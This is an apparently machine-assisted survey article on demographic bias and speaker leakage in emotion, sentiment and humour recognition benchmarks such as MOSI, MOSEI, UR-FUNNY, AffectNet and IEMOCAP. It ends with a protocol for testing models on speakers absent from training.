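The adjusted figure may also be wrong for a third speaker, C, because the sum covers only A and B. If C purses their lips when concentrating and is negative in 10% of those clips, 0.60 is too high by 50 percentage points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can collect images of every possible subject, and their sum includes only the people in the training data. SuCI, the training module that *Debiased Multimodal Understanding* builds on the second formula, is also limited to those in its training data. Adding speakers would bring the average closer to that of the population, but a given person may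 still be far from it.

Both methods weight people by their share of the training data, so a person with many clips dominates the result. If A had supplied 90% of the clips, the adjusted figure would be 0.84. The formula also requires examples of every speaker both with and without the cue. If B never pursed their lips, there would be no data on what pursed lips mean for B.

In the causal diagram behind SuCI, Y stands for the model's prediction, which the input does cause. But asking a contented person to purse their lips wouldn't make them dislike a film, so as an estimate of what pursed lips reveal about a person, the adjusted figure is safer to read as a reweighted average than as the effect of an intervention.

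### Two kinds of imbalance between groups

The formulas also apply when z is a demographic group. A model can learn that men in its training data are usually angry, or it can learn how men show anger and apply that to women. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) proves for speech models that the more a model mixes voice traits with meaning, the larger the average gaps between groups.

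*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of dataset imbalance, which can occur independently. Representational bias means that groups differ in size, as when 90% of the faces are men's. Stereotypical bias means that group and label are correlated, as when women make up most of the happy faces and few of the angry ones.

To measure representational bias, they recommend the effective number of species (ENS), which they borrowed from ecology:

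ENS = exp(−Σ_g p_g ln p_g)

where p_g is group g's share of the dataset. Two groups of equal size give an ENS of 2. If one group makes up 90% and the other 10%, the ENS is about 1.4, meaning that the dataset is about as diverse as one with 1.4 equal groups. If only one group is present, the ENS is 1.

For stereotypical bias they recommend Cramér's V, which uses the same chi-squared statistic as the MOSI test:

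χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, m − 1)))

The sum covers every combination of group and label, n is the number of images, k the number of groups and m the number of labels. V is 0 when group and label are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. For example, if 60 of 100 images of women are labelled happy and 40 angry, and the counts are reversed for 100 images of men, the expected count in each combination is 50, so χ² is 8 and V is √(8/200), or 0.2. Because of the division by n, V measures the strength of the association, whereas the MOSI probability does not.

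Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied these measures to 20 face datasets. Laboratory sets tended to have little stereotypical bias, because most include photos of each participant making every expression. Their participants were less diverse, however; JAFFE, for instance, contains only Japanese women. Sets collected through internet searches were more diverse but had more stereotypical bias. No dataset reached the threshold for a strong association.

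AffectNet is an example of the difference. Its training images are 50.5% female, which gives an ENS of almost exactly 2. But women make up 59.5% of the happy faces and only 28.1% of the angry ones, and V is 0.19. Counting women and men in the whole dataset would not reveal this imbalance. Some of it may come from the annotators. Chen and Joo found that they were less likely to label a woman angry than a man when both had lowered brows.

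### Training on deliberately biased faces

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, created 88 biased versions of AffectNet to find out which kind of bias passes from the data to the model. They started by balancing women and men within each of seven emotion classes. To create representational bias, they varied the share of women in all classes together, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. To create stereotypical bias, they varied it in one class at a time and kept the other six balanced. All versions had about 117,000 images and the same mix of emotions, so differences in results could not come from dataset size or class balance.

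They trained the same kind of network on each version and tested it on AffectNet's 3,488 test images. They repeated this process three times and averaged the results. The table gives women's recall minus men's, in percentage points, at the two extremes.

| Where the imbalance was | Recall compared | No women there | No men there |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven classes | Average of all emotions | −6 | +7 |
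| Angry class only | Anger | −44 | +47 |
| Neutral class only | Neutral | −69 | +76 |

Removing one sex from the training data reduced performance surprisingly little on average. The largest effect was on anger, where recall was 24 points lower for women than for men after training on men alone. Training on women alone had no comparable effect on men.

For anger, replacing all 58,685 women in the balanced data with men opened a gap of 24 points, but replacing only the 3,481 angry women opened a gap of 44. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model that has never seen a woman can't associate looking female with any emotion, so it applies what it has learned from men to women, and this works fairly well. If women appear in every class except anger, the model can learn to treat looking female as a clue that a face isn't angry.

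Most of the gap came from worse results for the missing group. When anger was unbalanced, that group's recall fell by up to 40 points, while the other group's rose by less than 10. Imbalance in an emotion mostly affected recall for that emotion alone, except with happy and neutral, the two largest classes. Imbalance in either of these changed recall for other emotions by up to 20 points, usually in the opposite direction, presumably because the model labelled more faces of the missing sex as those other emotions.

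The effect of imbalance also depends on the emotion. In similar experiments from 2023, recall for happy women was below 40% when the training data had no happy women, but above 85% once women made up more than a tenth of the happy faces. For anger, there was no similar range in which imbalance did little harm. The experiments also included an extreme version of the pattern of happy women and angry men, with only women in the happy class and only men in the angry class, as well as its reverse. Recall for anger, which was about 40% for both sexes with balanced data, fell to about 10% for whichever sex had no angry faces in training and rose to about 60% for the other.

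In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) extended the work to race. They trained 198 models on 66 dataset designs, with bias in the overall numbers, in the happy class alone, or in the angry and sad classes in opposite directions. They used seven measures of model bias, rather than recall alone, and checked how well each measure of dataset bias predicted them. Cramér's V, a measure of dataset bias, had a rank correlation of at least 0.53 with every measure of model bias, where 1 means that two measures rank the cases identically and 0 that their rankings are unrelated. The highest correlation, 0.70, was with a measure of how differently the model distributes its predictions across groups.

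Across all the experiments, measures of representational bias had almost no association with bias in the trained models, but that doesn't make representational bias harmless. Among models trained with only representational bias, one measure of it had an association of 0.83 with a measure of differences in recall. The effect was therefore consistent but small enough for stereotypical bias to hide it.

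A dataset can also have a modest Cramér's V and still produce a model that is very unfair about its rarer emotions. V was higher for the datasets with bias in the happy class than for those with opposite bias in anger and sadness, yet the models trained on the latter were more biased by most measures. A likely reason is that V counts images, and happy is by far the largest class, whereas the measures of model bias give each emotion equal weight.

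Biased training data made the models less accurate as well as less fair. In the experiments on gender, the error rate increased by up to 5% at the extremes of stereotypical bias. Removing the bias from the data would have improved both accuracy and fairness, although researchers often assume that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. However, the test images, which also came from AffectNet, were much less biased than the altered training sets. On a test set with the same stereotypes as the training data, a biased model could look more accurate than a fair one.

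The results for race are weaker evidence than those for gender. Balancing five racial groups left only about 15,000 training images per version, including 680 angry faces, and the error rate was about 8% higher than in the gender experiments. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also left out Indian and Southeast Asian faces because AffectNet has too few of them.

All these experiments used a program called FairFace to guess each person's gender or race from the image. Its accuracy for gender is between 92% and 98%, so a training set supposedly without women may still contain several thousand women. That could partly explain why removing women did so little harm. But the same errors affect the sets with no women in the angry class, and the gap there was still large.

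It is also unclear how far the weak effect of representational bias extends beyond gender in faces. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite earlier evidence that unequal numbers matter for age. Unequal numbers of women and men may also matter more for voices than for faces, because women's and men's voices differ in pitch.

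## What MOSI, MOSEI and UR-FUNNY contain and what they can measure

To find out whether a model has learned such shortcuts, researchers need to test it on people who were not in its training data. To compare its errors for different groups, they also need to know who those people are. Most work on multimodal sentiment and humour uses three public benchmarks, or shared datasets for comparing models: MOSI, MOSEI and UR-FUNNY. MOSI and UR-FUNNY are suitable for testing models on new people, but MOSEI may not be. As researchers normally use them, none of the three helps much in comparing groups.

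### MOSI

*MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues, 2016) contains 93 video blogs from YouTube, each two to five minutes long and usually showing one person facing the camera. Everyone speaks English, and the videos come from the United States or the United Kingdom. The speakers are 41 women and 48 men, most of them between about 20 and 30 years old. The paper mentions Caucasian, African-American, Hispanic and Asian speakers but doesn't give the number in each group.

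Two trained annotators marked where each opinion began and ended. This produced 2,199 clips, which on average last 4.2 seconds and contain 12 words. Five online workers then rated each clip from −3 to +3, and the average became the label. They were told to rate the speaker's sentiment, whether or not they agreed with it. Agreement between the workers was fairly good, at 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

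Papers give different numbers of speakers for MOSI. Wang and colleagues assumed that each of the 93 videos has a different speaker, and *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) also gives 93 speakers. The later paper on MOSEI gives 98. The original figure of 89 is the most credible because it comes from the people who collected the videos and includes a breakdown by sex.

Zadeh and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part in turn with a model trained on the other four. They kept all of a speaker's clips in the same part. Later work settled on one fixed split. *MultiBench* (2021), a collection of benchmarks for models with several kinds of input, lists 52 videos for training, 10 for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 31 for testing. These contain 1,284, 229 and 686 clips, for a total of 2,199. *Debiased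 Multimodal Understanding* gives 284 validation clips instead of 229, for a total of 2,254. The 284 is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps copied from the end of 1,284.

*MultiBench* describes the fixed split as a split by video. *Efficient Low-rank Multimodal Fusion with Modality-Specific Factors* (2018), which reports the same clip counts, states that no speaker from the training set appears in the test set. Even if that is wrong, at most four of the 31 test videos can show a person who also appears in the training or validation data, because 89 people made the 93 videos and only four videos are therefore a speaker's second or later one.

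Not every MOSI score comes from this split. *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis using Hierarchical Fusion with Context Modeling* (2018) notes that most research in the field used training and test data that might share speakers. *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, by Poria, Majumder and colleagues, lists speaker-exclusive testing among the issues researchers frequently ignore. The hierarchical fusion paper used its own MOSI split of 1,447 training clips and 752 test clips. About 49% of the training clips are positive, compared with 62% of the test clips, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right 62% of the time in testing. MOSI has so few speakers that the mix of labels depends heavily on which of them are in the test set.

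### MOSEI

*Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) introduced MOSEI, a larger successor to MOSI. The team wanted enough speakers to keep models from simply learning to recognise them, so it searched YouTube for videos on 250 topics and took no more than ten from any channel. Fourteen judges checked 5,000 videos and kept 3,228, from which the team selected 23,453 sentences. Three online workers rated each sentence for sentiment, on the same scale as MOSI, and for the strength of six emotions. Happiness is present in more than 12,000 sentences and fear in about 1,900.

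Some later papers describe MOSEI inaccurately. *MISA* (2020) gives its size as 5,000 videos, which was the number before the judges checked them. *FINE* (2025) calls the clips film reviews, but reviews of every kind make up only 16.2% of the videos.

The figure of 1,000 speakers is really a count of YouTube channels. The team considered it infeasible to identify individual people, because that would have meant comparing every speaker with every other by hand. A channel with three presenters therefore counts as one speaker, and a person who appears on two channels counts as two. The judges recorded a gender for each video, and the final set is 57% male and 43% female. The paper gives no figures for age, ethnicity or country.

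It also does not describe a split into training and test data. The usual split, which appears in *MIAR* (2026), has 16,326 training clips, 1,871 validation clips and 4,659 test clips, for a total of 22,856, which is 597 fewer than the original. *Multimodal End-to-End Sparse Model for Emotion Recognition* (2021) found that many samples in the processed data were misaligned, and that many clips in the standard split were missing from the raw data or vice versa, so it uses a new split. *Towards Explainable Fusion and Balanced Learning in Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2025) uses another version, with 4,643 test clips. Such small differences probably have little effect on the scores.

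Whether the standard split keeps speakers apart matters much more. *Debiased Multimodal Understanding* gives the clip counts for MOSEI but not whether speakers overlap. A split by video, which is nearly harmless in MOSI, would be a serious problem in MOSEI because the average channel supplied about three videos. If 71% of the videos went to training at random, a test video from a channel with three videos would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.29²) of having at least one of the other two in the training data. Comparing the channels in each part of the split would settle the question. Until somebody documents that comparison, it is safer not to treat a MOSEI score as the result of a speaker-independent test.

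A 2018 challenge used a separate MOSEI test set that the organisers withheld from participants. Blanchard, Moreira and colleagues (2018), in *Getting the subtext without the text*, entered a model that used only sound and images. Its F1 was 0.80 on the validation data but 0.63 on the withheld test set. New speakers may have contributed to the drop, but so may a different mix of labels or topics.

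### UR-FUNNY

*UR-FUNNY* (Hasan, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) uses audience laughter to label sentences from 1,866 TED talks by 1,741 speakers. TED's English transcripts mark where the audience laughed. The sentence just before each mark counts as a humorous punchline, and the sentences leading up to it serve as context. This gave 8,257 humorous examples. For the non-humorous examples, the team picked an equal number of sentences from the same set of talks, choosing ones with no laughter immediately after them.

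A model trained on UR-FUNNY's labels learns to predict when a TED audience will laugh. A dry joke that gets only smiles counts as not humorous. If audiences laugh more readily at jokes by famous speakers or by men, the labels will reflect that preference.

Taking humorous and non-humorous examples from the same talks makes it harder for a model to score well by recognising the topic or the stage. But the UR-FUNNY paper reports the balance of labels only for the whole dataset and for each part of the split, so some speakers may still have far more humorous examples than others.

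Hasan and colleagues state that UR-FUNNY's training, validation and test sets share no speakers, and their figures support this. The sets have 1,059, 294 and 388 speakers, which add up to the dataset's total of 1,741. If any speaker appeared in two sets, the sum would exceed the total. *Debiased Multimodal Understanding* instead describes the dataset as split by video.

Papers now often use a second version of UR-FUNNY, which leaves out noisy and overlapping examples and adds context, according to *Multimodal Large Language Models for End-to-End Affective Computing* (2025). It has 9,588 clips instead of 16,514, and 994 test clips instead of 3,290, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. *FINE* gives the second version's clip count but the first version's speaker count, which may no longer be correct.

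Hasan and colleagues chose TED partly because its speakers come from varied backgrounds, ethnic groups and cultures, but they give no counts of speakers by sex, ethnicity or first language.

### The usual scores

Models for MOSI and MOSEI normally predict a number between −3 and +3. Papers turn these predictions into several scores:

- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between prediction and label, so lower is better.
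- Seven-class accuracy is the share of clips for which prediction and label round to the same whole number.
- Binary accuracy is the share for which both fall on the same side of zero.
- F1, in this setting, usually treats positive and negative as two classes and averages their F1 scores, weighted by class size.

A prediction can be correct on one of these scores and wrong on another. If the label is 0.4 and the prediction is −0.2, both round to 0, so the prediction is correct for seven-class accuracy but wrong for binary accuracy. If the label is 1.4 and the prediction is 2.6, the prediction is wrong for seven-class accuracy but correct for binary accuracy, even though the error is twice as large. Some papers leave neutral clips out of binary accuracy and others count them as non-negative, while Blanchard and colleagues counted them with the negative clips. UR-FUNNY has only yes-or-no labels,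 so papers report plain accuracy, and guessing gives about 50%.

The original MOSI paper reports an MAE of 1.39 for always predicting the average label, 1.10 for the best model in 2016, and 0.61 for people who tried to predict the labels. An error of 0.61 is often enough to put a prediction in a neighbouring class, so seven-class accuracy is unlikely to come close to 100%.

The highest scores in *Debiased Multimodal Understanding*'s comparison were 42.4% for seven-class accuracy and 84.9% for binary accuracy on MOSI, and 54.6% and 85.8% on MOSEI. The model that accompanied MOSEI in 2018 scored 45.0% and 76.9% on that dataset. The best scores as of 2026 are probably higher, because more recent systems such as *FINE* use language models that take the rest of the sentence into account. The models whose results the paper reproduced used GloVe, a 2014 method that represents each word with a fixed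 list of numbers.

Seven-class accuracy also depends on the dataset. A model called MulT, trained on MOSI, correctly classified 39.5% of MOSI's test clips but 46.9% of MOSEI's. This is probably because more of MOSEI's labels lie close to zero, where a cautious prediction is often right, rather than because the model understood the unfamiliar speakers better. To measure what a model loses on a new dataset, researchers should therefore compare it with a model trained on that dataset and tested on the same clips. When trained on MOSEI, MulT correctly classified 51.2% of MOSEI's test clips, about four percentage points more than when trained on MOSI.

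### How much the scores can reveal about bias

Papers on these benchmarks usually report one score for the whole test set. Separate scores for individuals or for each sex would be easy to calculate but very imprecise on MOSI.

At an accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin of error for 686 independent clips is 2.7 percentage points. But the clips come from only 31 videos, and a model that misreads a person in one clip is likely to misread them in others. If errors on two clips of the same person had a correlation of just 0.1 (an invented figure), the 686 clips would carry as much information as about 220 independent ones, and the margin would be almost five points. Comparing two models on the same clips is more precise, because both are tested on the same difficult speakers. Still, a lead of half a point on MOSI amounts to only three or four clips.

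Differences between groups are harder to detect. If the test videos show 14 women and 17 men, about the same proportion as in the whole dataset, the gap in accuracy between women and men would have to be nine or ten points before chance became an unlikely explanation, under the same assumptions. Returning to the original paper's five-fold method, which tests the model on all 89 speakers, would lower that threshold to between five and six points. Researchers would also need to record which speakers are women, because the paper gives only totals.

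Scores for individuals are even less precise. A typical person in MOSI's test set has 22 clips, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 15 points even if the errors are independent. In the first version of UR-FUNNY, the average test speaker has between eight and nine clips, so an accuracy of 70% has a margin of about 30 points. A list of each speaker's accuracy would show large differences even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

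MOSEI has enough clips to compare results by sex, and its judges recorded the speakers' sex, but the results table in the original paper gives only overall scores. With 57% men and 43% women, the dataset's effective number of species is 1.98 out of a possible 2, so it has little representational bias by sex. The paper doesn't report sentiment separately for women and men, which is needed to calculate Cramér's V and check for stereotypical bias.

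MOSI and MOSEI allow a cross-dataset test, which *Debiased Multimodal Understanding* ran in both directions. *FINE* states that the two sets do not overlap and were collected and annotated independently. They are only partly independent, since both come from YouTube and the MOSEI team closely followed MOSI's annotation method. This similarity makes it less likely that a drop in accuracy comes from a change in what the labels mean. However, the topics, recordings and raters differ along with the speakers, so a drop cannot be attributed to the speakers alone.

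These benchmarks also don't cover people speaking languages other than English. CH-SIMS, a similar collection in Chinese, has 2,281 clips from films, television series and variety shows, and many of its speakers are performing. Its ratings run from −1 to +1, so researchers would have to convert the scale before comparing errors.

### Datasets with more information about people

The table shows the three benchmarks alongside five datasets that researchers often use to compare groups. The UR-FUNNY clip count is from its first version.

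| Dataset | Size | People | Personal attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI | 2,199 clips | 89 | Sex, as totals only |
| MOSEI | 23,453 clips | 1,000 channels | Sex, as judged from the video |
| UR-FUNNY | 16,514 clips | 1,741 | None reported |
| CREMA-D | 7,442 clips | 91 actors | Sex, age, race and ethnicity |
| IEMOCAP | About 10,000 clips | 10 actors | Sex |
| MSP-Podcast | More than 100,000 clips | More than 1,000 | Sex |
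| RAF-DB | About 30,000 images | Not identified | Sex, age group and race, as judged from the image |
| AffectNet | More than 400,000 hand-labelled images | Not identified | None; researchers estimate them with software |

CREMA-D is the dataset best suited to comparing groups of speakers. Its actors say the same 12 sentences in a range of emotions, so differences in wording or in the mix of emotions can't explain much of a gap between groups. However, all the emotion is acted. MSP-Podcast has natural speech from many more people, but it supports comparisons by sex and not by race.

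IEMOCAP records the sex of its actors, but with five women and five men, one unusual actor can create or hide a difference between the sexes. The recordings come from five sessions with two actors each, and *EMO-SUPERB* (2024), a benchmark for speech emotion recognition, reports that half of earlier studies split them at random. Splitting by actor doesn't fully keep each voice on one side of the split, because a clip of one actor often includes their partner's voice. *EMO-SUPERB* therefore puts both partners in a conversation on the same side.

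RAF-DB and AffectNet are large enough to compare groups for common emotions, but they don't identify the people in the images, so researchers can't be sure that nobody appears in both the training and test data. For text, the Equity Evaluation Corpus doesn't need real subjects because it uses sentences that differ only in a name or a word such as "he" or "she".

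## Accuracy on people absent from the training data

A speaker-independent test keeps everyone in the test set out of the training data. Many published scores for emotion recognition come from tests that don't do this, and the same models usually do worse on people they weren't trained on. The measured drops range from about one to 63 percentage points, depending on the dataset, the model and how the researchers prepared the clips.

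### How speakers leak into the test

Speaker leakage usually comes from a random split. If a researcher shuffles all the clips and sets aside, say, 20% for testing, nearly every speaker ends up in both the training and test sets. RAVDESS has a further problem because its actors say only two sentences and record each combination of sentence, emotion and intensity twice (Pepino, Riera and Ferrer, 2021, *Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings*). After such a split, a test clip has about an 80% chance of having a near-identical take in the training data.

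In *Emotion Recognition from Speech* (2019), Venkataramanan and Rajamohan called random splitting a form of data leakage and advised against it, but some researchers still use it. *EmoBox* (2024), a benchmark of many emotional speech datasets, uses different speakers for training and testing in most of them. It allows the same speakers in both if a dataset has fewer than four speakers, or if some speakers express certain emotions much more than other speakers do. Scores from datasets with such uneven emotions need particular caution, because recognizing the speaker helps a model most when each speaker has a typical emotion.

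Even when the training data contains no clips from the test speakers, information about them can also reach the model through normalisation, which usually means rescaling each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. *EMO-SUPERB* takes both numbers from the training data. Pepino and colleagues also tried computing them separately for each speaker, including test speakers, from all of that speaker's clips. This raised UAR from 75.7% to 84.3% on RAVDESS and from 65.8% to 67.2% on IEMOCAP.

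Whether this counts as cheating depends on the intended use. The model gets no labels from the test speakers, and a voice assistant with months of recordings of its owner could make the same adjustment, though a system with three seconds of a stranger's speech could not. Even the voice assistant would lack the balanced recordings of RAVDESS, where each actor performs nearly every emotion equally often. That balance makes the average over an actor's clips a fair baseline for the actor's voice, whereas an average over one angry telephone call would be skewed by the anger.

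A third route is augmentation, which adds altered copies of clips to the data, for instance with a higher pitch, a slower tempo or background noise. This is a sensible way to enlarge a small dataset if the researcher splits the data first and alters only the training clips. If the researcher alters the clips before splitting, an original may end up in the training data and its higher-pitched copy in the test set. The model can then label the copy correctly by recognising the recording.

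### Earlier warnings

Poria and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2018 by comparing accuracy with and without shared speakers:

| Input | IEMOCAP, shared | IEMOCAP, new | MOSI, shared | MOSI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 66.2% | 51.5% | 64.0% | 57.1% |
| Video | 60.3% | 41.8% | 62.1% | 58.5% |
| Words | 67.9% | 65.1% | 78.0% | 75.2% |
| All three | 81.7% | 71.6% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

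Models that used only words lost less than three points of accuracy on either dataset, presumably because a transcript contains few clues to who is speaking. On IEMOCAP, models that used only voice lost 15 points, and those that used only video lost 19. Models that used all three inputs lost only two points on MOSI, which has 89 speakers compared with ten in IEMOCAP. Models on MOSI also get most of their accuracy from the words.

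The accuracy losses on IEMOCAP may be underestimates. Poria and colleagues held out one actor at a time, so the training data still included clips of that actor's conversation partner, and those clips could contain the held-out actor's voice.

*Speaker Normalization for Self-supervised Speech Emotion Recognition* (Gat, Aronowitz and colleagues, 2022) tested two sizes of HuBERT on IEMOCAP, first with a random split, where the test speakers also appear in the training data, and then on new speakers. The larger model's accuracy was 78.3% with the random split and 71.9% on new speakers. The smaller model's was 71.2% and 68.9%, so the larger model gained more from having the test speakers in its training data.

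In *Designing and Evaluating Speech Emotion Recognition Systems*, Antoniou, Katsamanis and colleagues (2023) sorted published IEMOCAP results by whether the test speakers were absent from the training data. *EMO-SUPERB* cites this review for the claim that leakage typically improves performance by 4.011%. That figure equals the difference between the two groups' average UAR, but the groups consist largely of different models. The four models that appear in both groups give a better estimate, with accuracy 6.5 to 6.9 points lower on new speakers.

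Antoniou and colleagues recommended a common procedure for IEMOCAP, with four emotion classes and ten rounds of testing. Each round uses one actor for testing, one for validation and eight for training. The problem of the partner's voice remains when the partner is one of the training speakers. They also tried to reproduce nine published models and succeeded with five. A sixth model had a published accuracy of 73.7% with random splits but reached only 63.8% under the recommended procedure. Part of that drop came from adding the "happy" clips, which the model's developers had left out.

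### Seven models with familiar and new speakers

In *Beyond Accuracy* (October 2026), Baah-Mensah and Owusu made the broadest comparison of models and datasets. They describe the effect of leakage as previously unmeasured, although Poria, Gat and their colleagues had measured it earlier.

They took seven model configurations from five papers. One puts a small trained network on top of a frozen wav2vec 2.0. Another, EmoFormer, combines a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, with a transformer. Three related configurations use a convolutional network alone, with LSTM layers, or with GRU layers. LSTM and GRU layers are recurrent, meaning they process sound in sequence. The last two are a recurrent network with attention and a transformer that processes sound as an image called a spectrogram.

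Baah-Mensah and Owusu trained each configuration on RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE, which gave 21 pairs of model and dataset. In one condition they split the clips at random. In the other they used different people for training, validation and testing, and computed normalisation statistics from the training data only. The table gives average accuracy with familiar speakers, then with new ones.

| Configuration | RAVDESS (24 speakers) | EMO-DB (10 speakers) | SAVEE (4 speakers) |
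|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | 84.7% → 70.8% | 96.8% → 89.9% | 84.4% → 58.8% |
| EmoFormer | 91.5% → 55.2% | 93.4% → 64.2% | 89.1% → 29.6% |
| Convolutional | 84.7% → 36.9% | 92.5% → 54.9% | 88.1% → 25.0% |
| Convolutional with LSTM | 83.1% → 41.0% | 91.7% → 55.4% | 84.4% → 24.8% |
| Convolutional with GRU | 82.2% → 38.2% | 92.3% → 53.0% | 83.3% → 28.5% |
| Recurrent with attention | 74.2% → 52.1% | 79.0% → 60.0% | 64.4% → 33.0% |
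| Spectrogram transformer | 52.4% → 38.5% | 61.7% → 53.4% | 54.9% → 33.1% |

Accuracy fell in all 21 pairs of model and dataset, by between 6.9 and 63.1 points. EmoFormer lost almost 60 points on SAVEE, while wav2vec 2.0 lost seven on EMO-DB and still recognised acted emotion well. A small loss can also mean that a model's accuracy was already low, as with the spectrogram transformer.

The random-split scores don't indicate how well these models perform on strangers. Human accuracy on SAVEE makes the scores look suspicious even without the results on new speakers. *Subjective evaluation*, from CVSSP, the University of Surrey laboratory that recorded the dataset, reports that listeners identified 66.5% of the emotions from sound alone. Five of the seven configurations beat the listeners by at least 16 points with familiar speakers, but none did with new ones.

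Baah-Mensah and Owusu's results don't prove their conclusion that most of the published performance on acted speech comes from recognising speakers rather than emotions. According to CVSSP's *Corpus design*, each SAVEE actor recorded 30 neutral clips and 15 of each of the other six emotions. A program that could recognise only the actor would do best by always answering "neutral", which would be right 25% of the time. EmoFormer's 89.1% must therefore come from more than recognising the actor, such as having learned how each actor performs each emotion or having been trained on nearly identical clips.

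Altered copies probably account for much of the loss. The random-split condition followed the original papers, which for EmoFormer and the three convolutional configurations meant altering the clips before splitting them. The condition with new speakers used unaltered test clips, so the two conditions differ in more than the speakers. The four configurations with altered copies lost 46 points on average, and the other three lost 18. On each dataset, every configuration with altered copies lost more than every one without. The architectures also differ, so this comparison can't show exactly how much the copies contributed.

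EmoFormer's result on a fourth dataset, EARS, also suggests that altered copies matter. Its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 49.6%, although EARS has 107 speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu used 749 clips with seven emotions. If the speakers contributed equally, that is exactly one clip per speaker and emotion, so a random split of the original clips would leave no other example of the same person expressing the same emotion. The speaker's other clips would then help the model only indirectly, while an altered copy of the test clip would have the correct label.

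SAVEE is a poor basis for general conclusions because it contains only four men, aged 27 to 31. Using one man for testing and one for validation leaves two for training, although the paper's text gives three. The random-split models were trained on all four. A model's failure to generalise from two men to another reveals little about how it would perform if trained on hundreds of people. Two of the convolutional configurations did no better on new SAVEE speakers than always answering "neutral" would. Better results are possible, since CVSSP reached 61% on new speakers with a much older type of classifier, although it normalised each speaker's features separately.

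The size of the loss also depends on the number of emotions. On EMO-DB, the recurrent network with attention lost 19 points with seven emotions and 7 points with four. The spectrogram transformer lost 8 and 3 points, respectively. This may partly explain why the IEMOCAP studies, which used four emotions, found smaller losses.

### Depression detection as a controlled test

Yeh and colleagues (April 2026) avoided several of these problems, but their task was depression screening. It is related to emotion recognition but easier to solve by recognising the speaker, because all of a person's clips have the same label. The size of their effect therefore can't be applied to emotion recognition.

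Yeh and colleagues divided the 189 people in DAIC-WOZ into groups of 151 and 38. Each person in the smaller group had given one interview, and half of the segments from each interview formed a test set of 714 segments. One training set contained 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For a second training set, they replaced 714 of those segments with the unused halves of the 38 interviews. The two training sets were therefore the same size, and the test segments were the same. The last column below shows how often a classifier could identify the speaker from the model's features when the training and test sets shared speakers.

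| Model | New speakers | Familiar speakers | Speaker identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| The same with adversarial training | 62.36% | 94.78% | 67.25% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with all layers combined, fine-tuned | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| The same with adversarial training | 66.57% | 96.49% | 88.66% |
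| XLS-R with hand-made features, fine-tuned | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model was almost perfectly accurate on speakers in its training data but barely useful on new ones. XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, retained little information about who was speaking and gained much less accuracy when it had trained on the speakers. This is consistent with the gains coming from recognizing the speaker, though the two models differ in other ways.

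The fine-tuned model's 58.74% is only four points better than giving every test segment the same answer, which would almost certainly have been right 54.76% of the time. This baseline is inferred from another model, which scored 54.76% in both conditions with an F1 of 0.7077. A constant answer would get exactly these scores if 391 of the 714 segments had that label. The test segments had a different balance from the 189 people, for whom "not depressed" would be right 133 times, or 70.4%. The best model beat the test baseline by almost 16 points, but with only 38 people the margin of error is about 15 points if a person's segments tend to be right or wrong together.

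Yeh and colleagues also tried adversarial training to hide the speaker's identity. In the fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model, it reduced speaker identification from 90.95% to 67.25%, still far above the 2.63% expected from guessing. Accuracy on new speakers rose by less than four points, and a gap of 32 points remained. In the model that combines all layers, adversarial training reduced accuracy on new speakers.

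Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that wav2vec 2.0 lost less accuracy on new speakers in the emotion experiments because its features are largely independent of the speaker. In Yeh and colleagues' test, however, the speaker could be identified from the frozen model's features 95.94% of the time. Freezing may help mainly by limiting what the model can memorise, since familiar speakers raised the frozen model's score by 23 points and the fine-tuned model's by 39.

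The design doesn't separate the effect of a person's voice from the effect of the recording conditions. Familiar speakers' training and test segments came from the same interview, so they shared a room, a microphone and a day. The paper presents this condition as a model of repeat diagnosis, in which a clinic has earlier recordings of a patient. A patient may have recovered since then, and a model that had learned to link the voice with the old diagnosis would give the wrong diagnosis with high confidence. DAIC-WOZ can't be used to test for this because no participant's label changes.

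Researchers have also disagreed about how to interpret such gaps. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* recounts a 2017 exchange in which Saeb and colleagues argued that random splits greatly understate a diagnostic model's errors. Little and colleagues replied that testing on new people can overstate them, if people differ so much that the model fails to learn the general pattern. The paper proposes testing whether a model recognises people by shuffling the diagnoses among participants, giving all of a person's recordings the same false label, and training the model again. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with disease, so a model that still predicts them well must be recognising the participants. The method requires one fixed label per person, so it doesn't suit ordinary emotion datasets.

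### A protocol for testing on new people

A researcher with a set of labelled clips could proceed as follows:

1. Group the clips by person. Keep conversation partners in the same group, and if nobody has identified the speakers, group by video or channel.
2. Split the groups into training, validation and test sets before doing anything else. Use the official split if it separates speakers, as it does in MSP-Podcast 2.0, which has 267,905 clips from 3,641 people according to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026).
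3. Compute normalisation statistics from the training data, and alter only training clips. If users will supply earlier recordings, report results with speaker normalisation separately and compute the statistics from clips outside the test set.
4. Check whether the sentences reveal the emotion. Most SAVEE sentences belong to a single emotion, so a model could learn the sentences and still do well on new speakers.
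5. Choose the model, its settings and when to stop training without using the test speakers.
6. Calculate a score for each person, then report the average over people and the score of a majority guess.
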